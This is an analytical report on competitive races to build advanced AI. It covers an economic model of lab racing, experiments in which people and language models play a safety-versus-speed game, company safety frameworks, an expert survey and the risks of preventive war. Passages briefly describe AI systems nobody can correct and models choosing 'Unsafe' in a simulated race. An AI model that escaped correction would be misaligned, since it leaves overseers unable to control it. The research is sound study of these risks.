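*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that companies racing to build general intelligence lack the usual reason to hold back without a rule. In standard investment theory, a firm should wait when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. But if a catastrophe would hurt every company equally and is equally likely whoever gets there first, a company that lets a rival go ahead still faces the whole danger and also loses the prize. The risk of catastrophe therefore does not affect its decision, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

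That is an extreme case, since a company that slows down may well make a catastrophe less likely for everyone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much this reduction in risk would matter to a laboratory in a race. His model covers what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

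Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Each also spends 5 per cent on safety research and uses what remains to serve customers. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Otherwise, each has a business of some value, and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize, and a laboratory one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win 55 per cent of the time.

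The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. It comes partly from having a capable model in use and partly from training a stronger one. Safety research steadily builds up knowledge that reduces both risks, and a year of it at the usual level cuts the later hazard to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Slowing AI development therefore gives safety research time to catch up, but it also means spending longer with each dangerous model.

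Gan then asks how much safer a month's delay would have to make everyone before a laboratory accepted it. In his main case:

1. Receiving its eventual payoff a month later costs the laboratory 0.25 per cent of its value.
2. Falling a month behind its rivals reduces its chance of winning the prize, which costs another 2.5 per cent.
3. Its delay makes all three laboratories more likely to survive, but it counts only the benefit to itself. The benefits to the three of them must therefore add up to three times its own cost of 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent.

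Under a common rule, all three laboratories wait together, so none falls behind, and whoever sets the rule considers the danger to all of them. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it raises their chance of survival by at least 0.25 per cent of its current level. Racing laboratories wait only if the improvement is at least 33 times as large.

If *V* is the fall in total hazard from one more month of delay, laboratories under a common rule wait the extra month when *V* ≥ *r*, while a racing laboratory waits only when *V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The racing threshold contains *Nr* instead of *r* because each laboratory ignores the danger it imposes on the others. The last term reflects the incentive to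 move early to improve the odds of winning the prize.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
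| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Ending the contest for the prize would lower the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, out of the 69 that a common rule removes. But Gan warns that this figure depends on removing the contest first. If laboratories first took full account of the danger they impose on others, the chance of catastrophe would already fall to 33 per cent, and ending the contest would then account for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The contest and the neglect of danger make each other worse, because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm it does has less reason to hold back in pursuit of the prize.

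The common rule in the third row allows only six chips in every ten thousand to be used for capability work, which is close to a halt. Development eventually finishes because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, but it takes 51 months longer than racing. AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up, so the United States could hardly adopt such a rule alone without losing its lead. The version limited to 12 months is a better guide to what an American lead could make possible, and it achieves about two fifths of the reduction.

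Gan's figures for different numbers of laboratories assume that adding a laboratory does not in itself make the industry more dangerous at a given speed. If each new laboratory did add danger, the others might slow down when it joined. In his calculations, total risk would still rise with each laboratory added, from one to five.

If each laboratory in this model immediately published everything it learned about capability, all three would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, because none could get ahead. Each would also bear the full danger of its own research, because every discovery would push all three forward. Real open releases fall well short of this, since companies keep some research private and publish the rest late. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

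### One company's restraint and the September accord

Gan finds that if one laboratory cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent while the other two remain free to choose, they reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, a reduction about 27 per cent as large as the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A milder limit also achieves much less when one laboratory adopts it alone than when it applies to all. A laboratory that cut its capability research to 10 per cent would reduce the overall risk by only seven percentage points.

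With these numbers, when one laboratory nearly stops, the others slow down a little because it is no longer much of a threat to their prize. This is more encouraging than the claim that restraint is pointless because others will take over. But when the prize is smaller compared with the rest of the business, a slight slowdown by one laboratory makes the others speed up.

Even if all three laboratories promised to slow down, the promise would be fragile because each could gain by secretly speeding up again. An agreement between companies to limit their research may also violate competition law, which restricts deals between rivals. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

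Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Each company would still gain as much as before by arriving a month earlier, so the accord would not slow the race. Turning its terms into law would make the audits compulsory but would not change that incentive.

The accord could still reduce the danger if it led companies to do more safety work. If every laboratory had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The laboratories would still put all their remaining computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 per cent.

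Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If its productivity rose 25 per cent and the laboratories kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 per cent. But the laboratories would speed up as the danger fell, so the chance would fall only to 66 per cent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tests, this speeding up cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain.

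The accord does not require companies to spend any particular share on safety, so these calculations describe its possible effects. They also leave out the most direct way an audit could help, which is catching a dangerous fault that the company then fixes. Gan says that the model does not cover how well the accord's monitoring would work.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Gan's numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. He took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies from AI Futures Project, which had offered them "for the sake of example" and called itself highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would. The model therefore shows what a common rule would change if laboratories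 raced this hard, but it is not evidence that they do.

The most important assumption is that safety research works and keeps working. At Gan's rate of learning, 69 months of research would remove more than 99 per cent of the danger posed by a model of a given capability. If researchers learned nothing, extra months would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow development. Anyone who thinks alignment research is close to useless should therefore reject this case for a slowdown, unless they have some other use for the time.

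A common rule has a smaller benefit if the estimated danger is lower. If racing carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the rule would reduce it to 3.8 per cent, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. On average, the danger to others, which developers neglect, would then explain more of the gap than the prize would.

Below about 11.8 per cent, the explanation based on the prize fails. Impatience and neglect of others would by themselves push laboratories past the assumed speed, so no level of competition could explain that speed. This is a problem because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan replies that his figure should be higher than most estimates, since it applies only to a takeoff at full speed. Even at 5 per cent, a month's delay at racing speed would reduce the total hazard by slightly more than a common rule requires, so the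 three laboratories would still do slightly better by slowing down together.

The calibration also fails if takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months. The same total danger then falls in a shorter time, and rushing through it avoids more months of exposure. If Gan keeps the original strength of the contest instead of refitting it, laboratories race as fast as they can, but a common rule still lowers the risk substantially, from 77 to about 10 per cent in a nine-month takeoff. A slower takeoff makes little difference to the comparison.

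How fast laboratories race depends heavily on how much a head start helps them win the prize. If a head start were half as useful, they would spend 8 per cent of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 per cent. If it were twice as useful, they would race at the maximum speed, and the chance would be 81 per cent. Nobody has measured how useful a head start would be in this market, where customers can switch to a later model.

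The laboratories in Gan's model also choose one research share at the start and never change it, so they cannot slow down after a warning or respond when a rival slows down. Because he fixes safety spending at 5 per cent, his model cannot show that competition makes companies spend too little on safety. A laboratory that could choose its safety spending would move computing power from customers to safety, since serving customers earns it nothing in the model. The argument that competition reduces safety spending rests on Armstrong and colleagues and on Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Gan adds that competition also leaves too little time.

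His common rule maximises the laboratories' expected payoff. It leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what it would gain from having better AI sooner. The best speed for the public could therefore be slower or faster than the best speed for the laboratories.

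## How people, AI models and companies behave when they may fall behind

Formal models of a race predict what competitors would do if they responded to incentives in the way assumed. To observe actual behavior, researchers have run games that imitate an AI race, first with people and then with language models. Companies have also written down what they will do if a rival is less careful, and a large panel of experts has estimated how much harm competition could cause. Nearly all of this evidence concerns firms. Nobody can run an experiment on rival governments, so the findings apply to the US and Chinese governments mostly by analogy.

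### A race for a two-pound prize

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, reported on a game that 340 people completed online. Each participant played the part of a company racing against one other participant, under these rules:

1. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps.
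2. Each round also paid a few points. Two Safe players got 1 point each, and two Unsafe players got 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
3. The game lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be the last.
4. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied split the prize.
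5. The winner, or both players in a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. The loser kept the small payments from each round and faced no setback.

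The rules imply the following average earnings, in points, for a player who makes the same choice in every round.

| Choices throughout the game | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against a Safe rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe against an Unsafe rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

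If players had to choose once for the whole game, the 60 per cent version would be a trust game, in which each player does best by matching the rival. In the 10 per cent version, Unsafe would pay more whatever the rival did, and two Unsafe players would earn slightly more than two Safe ones. Choosing Unsafe in that group was therefore a sensible gamble.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. They also predicted that people's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and their taste for risk made no measurable difference. The researchers later added the 10 per cent group, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

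They then looked for patterns that they had not planned to test. The strongest was that players tended to copy their rivals. If both players had just chosen Safe and one had an even chance of choosing Unsafe next, they estimated that this chance would be about 65 per cent if the rival had just played Unsafe instead. It would be about 57 per cent if both had still chosen Safe but the player were one step further behind. Falling a full step behind takes two rounds of playing Safe against an Unsafe rival. Being one step further behind therefore made less difference than the rival's last move, and about as much as the gap between the 10 per cent group and the other two.

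The evidence that trailing players take more risks is weak, despite the paper's title. The estimate is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance (*p* = 0.113) if the calculation leaves out each player's first move. It also covers only rounds that follow a Safe choice by both players. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that leaders were more inclined than trailing players to choose Unsafe again. A simpler calculation that pools all these situations shows no sign that trailing players took more risks. That could be misleading, because Unsafe play puts people ahead, so the leaders include many of the boldest players. But the data give much stronger support to the claim that people copy a reckless rival than to the claim that they panic when they fall behind.

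The experiment also can't show that competition makes people reckless, because every participant had a rival. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the theory of why developers spend too little on safety is about disasters that harm everyone. Han received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI rules, though the paper reports its failed predictions.

### Language models in the same race

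*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, August 2026) reported how seven language models played the same game, each against a copy of itself. The researchers compared the models with the human participants over the first five rounds and trained a statistical model to predict each player's later choices.

| Player | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | What best predicted the next choice |
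|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Who was ahead, and by how much |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | The rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | The maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing in particular |
| People | 56% | The rival's last move |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% | The maximum risk for two, the rival's last move for one |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its choices were hard to predict from anything in the game, whereas people copied their rivals. Even so, the statistical model predicted people's choices only slightly better than guessing.

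People also varied far more than any of the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human participants, but only two in the games played by Claude Opus 5. That model played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was high, which is roughly the best strategy according to the earnings table. People changed their behaviour much less as the risk rose.

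Instructions affected the models' choices more than anything in the game itself. Pham and colleagues told some models to act as an executive with one of six levels of appetite for risk. Moving from the most cautious level to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI agents decide how much testing to do, the wording of the agents' instructions could matter more than how close the rival is.

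Pham and colleagues ran races of three, four and five players with only two models, both small ones from OpenAI. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84 to 87 per cent of the time. Neither model showed the steady rise in danger that some theories predict as competitors join, but this was a poor test because adding players also changed the payments and lengthened the instructions.

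Position had no consistent effect in these larger races either. With no instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. Under the boldest instructions, it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the order reversed because a model that often plays Unsafe is more likely to be leading.

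It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension thoroughly in an eighth model, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models in the comparison may have done better, but a low rate of Unsafe choices doesn't prove that a model weighed speed against danger and preferred caution.

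### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

Some companies have put in writing how a rival's carelessness could change their own safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which safeguards a model needs once it could help cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that accelerates AI research. If another developer builds or releases a system with such abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may make the change only if:

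- the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI published it in April 2025. OpenAI presents the third condition as a guard against a race to the bottom, and it provides some protection. Two companies that both followed the clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the other. But if a single developer had no safeguards, the clause could still let all the others weaken theirs towards that level.

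The reasoning behind the clause is stronger for weapons than for loss of control. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, guarding OpenAI's model prevents less harm. But a second system that nobody can correct adds its own danger, whatever the first one is doing. The clause still applies to AI that accelerates AI research, which OpenAI itself links to keeping humans in control. The condition about overall risk should rule out most uses of the clause in that area, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself.

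In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its official safety framework under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. California can enforce the newer document, while the older Preparedness Framework also contains practices that go beyond what the law requires.

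### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), removed that commitment in February 2026. It separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the entire industry should do, and says Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

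Anthropic calls the difficulty of stopping alone a collective action problem. It argues that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do useful safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME, in remarks reported by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

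This is the best documentary evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason in its own policy. However, the policy also says that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was preparing for a rival that might undercut it, but no rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. Another reason for the change was that Anthropic had come to think fixed lists of required controls were too rigid. Since a promise to pause could have become very expensive, the company also had a commercial interest in dropping it, whether or not the argument about rivals was sound.

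The new policy still promises to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in building such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
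| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The first row fits the theory that a lead allows a company to be safer, since Anthropic promises to use its lead to be cautious and to stop waiting once the lead has gone. The second row describes how a player in a trust game behaves, and it would fit well with proposals for limits that laboratories agree among themselves. The last row describes the situation that worries people most about a race, which the old promise would have covered.

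If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because others pose similar risks, its policy requires it to publish how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the decision. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not have to stay safer than the less careful rival to go ahead. By late May 2026, it had issued three further versions of the policy.

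Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. He thinks press accounts of Anthropic bowing to competition oversimplify but don't seem wrong. The critics have a good point about reliability, because the old promise was most valuable in exactly the circumstances that Anthropic now gives as a reason for not keeping it. When a company withdraws a promise before it is tested, its rivals have little reason to rely on the next one.

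It is less clear that the old promise would have made the world safer. Anthropic says that pausing alone could make matters worse. In Gan's model, everyone becomes somewhat safer when one laboratory nearly halts, but the model leaves out any damage that laboratory's absence might do to safety research elsewhere, which is a large part of Anthropic's argument. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a frontier company contributes to everyone's safety, and neither has measured it.

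### Shorter tests and delayed releases

There is less public evidence about how long companies test their models and when they release them than about what they promise in their policies. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's 2025 framework came out shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. OpenAI explains in the framework that it was releasing better models more often and so needed tests that could keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, while slower work such as expert investigation happens periodically or when the company's safety advisers ask for it.

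OpenAI attributes the faster releases to technical progress, since better reasoning methods could produce new abilities with less training. A shorter test is not necessarily worse if software now does in hours what used to take people weeks. Showing that competition had reduced safety would require finding a danger that the longer process would have caught, or internal records showing that managers cut a test short because a rival was about to release a model.

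Anthropic restricted Mythos, a powerful product, because of its hacking ability, even though the company had dropped its general promise to pause. This is evidence that a company can show restraint despite competition. But Anthropic had an early lead with Mythos, so the case doesn't show what the company would do with a rival weeks behind.

Both companies also retain some commitments that would slow them down. Anthropic says it will maintain its current protections against people using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons, whatever other developers do. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of any model that reaches the highest danger level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the clause about rivals also covers that level, so OpenAI could in principle weaken the requirement in response to a less careful competitor.

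### What 272 experts expect

Surveys of experts can cover dangers that have not happened yet, but they measure informed opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer a survey anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The specialists rated 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, in three rounds between September and November 2025.

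Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to the release of unsafe systems, shared the highest average severity score, 3.49 out of 5, with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of competitive dynamics causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 per cent if governments and companies added no new safeguards, and at about 7 per cent if they adopted "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

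Saeri and colleagues define a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to society. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of human extinction, since a very expensive accident could also count. The fall to 7 per cent was among the largest in the study, which might mean that experts consider the problem easier to fix than most, or that the risk started high and so had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the safeguards, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

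The experts rated only risks within their own specialities, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. When all of them chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics were not among the top five. They are also specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and earlier research has found that such specialists often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than proven forecasters do. The study is not fully independent of the two game experiments, because Han is one of its authors. Many of the experts who took part are also authors.

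Its definition of competitive dynamics covers both AI developers and "state-like actors". Experts worried about a company rushing a product launch and experts worried about a contest between the United States and China would have entered their estimates under the same heading. The 16.6 per cent figure therefore cannot show how much of the danger comes from the rivalry between the two countries, or how much would remain if they settled it and the companies kept competing.

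## How fear of a rival's lead could lead to conflict

Even without an AI safety failure, a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI may launch a preventive attack. Such an attack uses force, including cyberattacks, to weaken a rival before a conflict that may never happen.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the country that starts it could lose, the race could cause a war, and people could lose control of the winning system. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but the third is new. Of the three, only war becomes more likely as people expect AI to work better.

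### Five pressures towards war

One pressure toward conflict is that AI is hard to measure. Inspectors can count missiles, but tests of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could study the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. Either could also enter a crisis unaware that the other had already hacked its systems.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes conflicting views on what to do. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before general intelligence arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads competitors to cut corners. Kreps's solution depends on openness, which is hard to expect from racing rivals.

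A second pressure is fear of a sudden shift in power. A state that expects to be much weaker next year has a reason to fight now. If AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, the government that was behind might have only months to decide whether the threat was real.

Nuclear weapons deter attack because a country that suffers a surprise strike can still retaliate. Some analysts worry that AI could undermine this ability by finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or by making missile defence nearly perfect. Even if they are wrong, a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate could be quicker to fire in a crisis.

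Faster weapons also leave less time to think, which creates pressure to automate decisions. A weaker state that was losing ground might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Several countries have given assurances that they won't do this, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) casts doubt on the popular fear that AI will start a nuclear war, which it traces through decades of film and television. But Rendall and colleagues also worry about people, because officials in a crisis might rely too heavily on a system that an enemy could trick.

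The fifth pressure is Taiwan, because a race would raise the value of the island's chip factories and make a crisis there more likely to become a war. AI facilities could also come under attack in a war that began for other reasons. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

AI could also make peace easier, for example by helping countries monitor arms agreements. Rendall and colleagues accept that its overall effect on international relations is very hard to predict.

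### When an attack would seem worthwhile

RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025) concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Its analysis uses four variables, which Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the kind of power shift a government expects, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway.

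Suppose a state is deciding whether to attack a rival to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. Let *p* be the chance that the rival will gain that advantage and use it, *L* the loss if that happens, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *C* the losses from attacking, including those from retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile only if *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*.

Suppose a government thinks that domination by its rival would be five times as bad as the war it would have to fight to prevent it. If an attack were certain to work, the government would attack once *p*, the probability of domination if it did not attack, rose above 20 per cent. If the attack had only an even chance of working, *p* would have to exceed 40 per cent. If retaliation would be as bad as domination, no attack would be worthwhile. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a frightened government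 might still hold back.

Rendall and colleagues' reasons for doubt fit this calculation. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would keep *p* low. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, so *s* may be low too. *C* is enormous because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons.

China may not want to stop American progress in AI. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might let the United States develop the technology first, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy work that China hoped to learn from.

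These reasons depend on what leaders believe. According to the RAND study, an attack is most likely if they expect AI to bring explosive growth and a lasting military advantage to whoever gets it first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar pattern in crisis exercises, where participants who thought artificial general intelligence would give an advantage to the first country to get it wanted a more aggressive American response, though not necessarily an attack. Clark points out that people who warn about powerful AI may make an attack more likely by convincing leaders that it will transform the world.

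RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* (roughly, "Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence") says that uncertainty could strengthen the pressure to act, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against an unclear danger. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving at an explosive rate. They also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

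The leading country might be the one to attack. The RAND study finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent one. This may be because a country that already has the technology knows its value and may have better means of attack. If so, a large American lead could remove one danger but create another, because Washington might be tempted to strike if China began to catch up.

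### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

In another chapter of the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not undo the effects of nuclear weapons. These weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it extremely dangerous to invade. If Fearon is right, even spectacular growth from AI would not let either the United States or China conquer the other.

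AI would undermine nuclear deterrence only if it let a country destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon doubts that it could do either. A disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test it under real conditions. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable and with no backup, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of success.

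The other side could also respond with decoys, isolated communications and new ways to deliver its weapons. A commander could even choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and no intelligence could predict the choice without seeing the result.

Fearon's argument is mainly about conquering a nuclear-armed state, so it does not rule out other wars. He accepts that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize territory that is less vital, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Efforts to protect nuclear forces against AI could also create dangers. But he expects AI to threaten security more by helping individuals and small groups make biological weapons or spread distrust.

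Rendall and colleagues object that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. People guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty but no reason to think such a breakthrough is likely. Fearon adds that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing to get it first would make little sense, since no government could be trusted with such power.

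Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what it can do. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail could still attack, so Fearon's argument can help prevent an attack only if the leaders of both countries accept it.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using the fear of attack to restrain both sides. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Their argument has three steps:

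1. If a rival builds superintelligence and loses control of it, every country is in danger. If the rival keeps control, it can dominate the others.
2. Other states therefore have a reason to sabotage the project in either case.
3. Each government expects this, so it has little reason to begin a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a situation in which rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threats range from covert interference to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists by default, because a very large AI project is hard to protect.

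To keep the standoff stable, governments would need to explain in advance how they might escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI services. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as a 1972 treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to provide time for better inspection, and do not expect it to last for decades.

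*Against racing to AGI* notes that mutual deterrence would slow both countries' AI development, whereas a race speeds it up. That is a clear attraction of the proposal, but the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in several ways.

The red lines are unclear because AI improves gradually, and no particular model marks the start of a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Mueller says an explicit red line makes a threat more believable but lets the opponent go right up to it. Leaders also dislike promising in advance how they will retaliate.

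Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble judging how close a country is to general intelligence. A false alarm could trigger an attack on a harmless project, while a secret project could go undetected and so escape the threat of attack. The victim of a covert attack might also blame the wrong country. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. The United States could therefore retaliate against China for a Russian attack.

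*Against racing to AGI* argues that sabotage would slow AI progress but could not stop it permanently. Sabotage could also escalate into a military conflict. If developers learned to resist everything short of missile strikes, missile strikes would be the only threat left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

This leads to opposite advice about protecting AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres to stay vulnerable so that the threat of attack remains believable. The RAND study that Clark describes recommends spreading data centres out and hardening them, so that an attack looks less likely to work. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. In the calculation above, protection lowers *s*, which makes a needless war less likely but superintelligence easier to pursue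 without interference. Whether to protect data centres depends on which of those dangers is greater.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of attack with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. This approach seems safer while nobody can reliably tell a bid for dominance from a large commercial project, but it requires rivals to believe one another's assurances.

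### How a leading country could reassure its rivals

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. The paper recommends that the United States consider doing this for its own sake, because a preventive war against it would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

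Reassuring a rival is difficult for two main reasons. Breaking a promise that would seriously harm a country today may do it little harm once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. The country's leaders may also change, or may become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

In Patell and Guest's model, a rival does not know whether the United States is restrained or aggressive. An aggressive United States would keep a promise not to dominate only if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain from domination. Damage to its reputation might not be enough to deter it, since American voters may not punish a broken promise to an adversary and other countries may no longer be able to.

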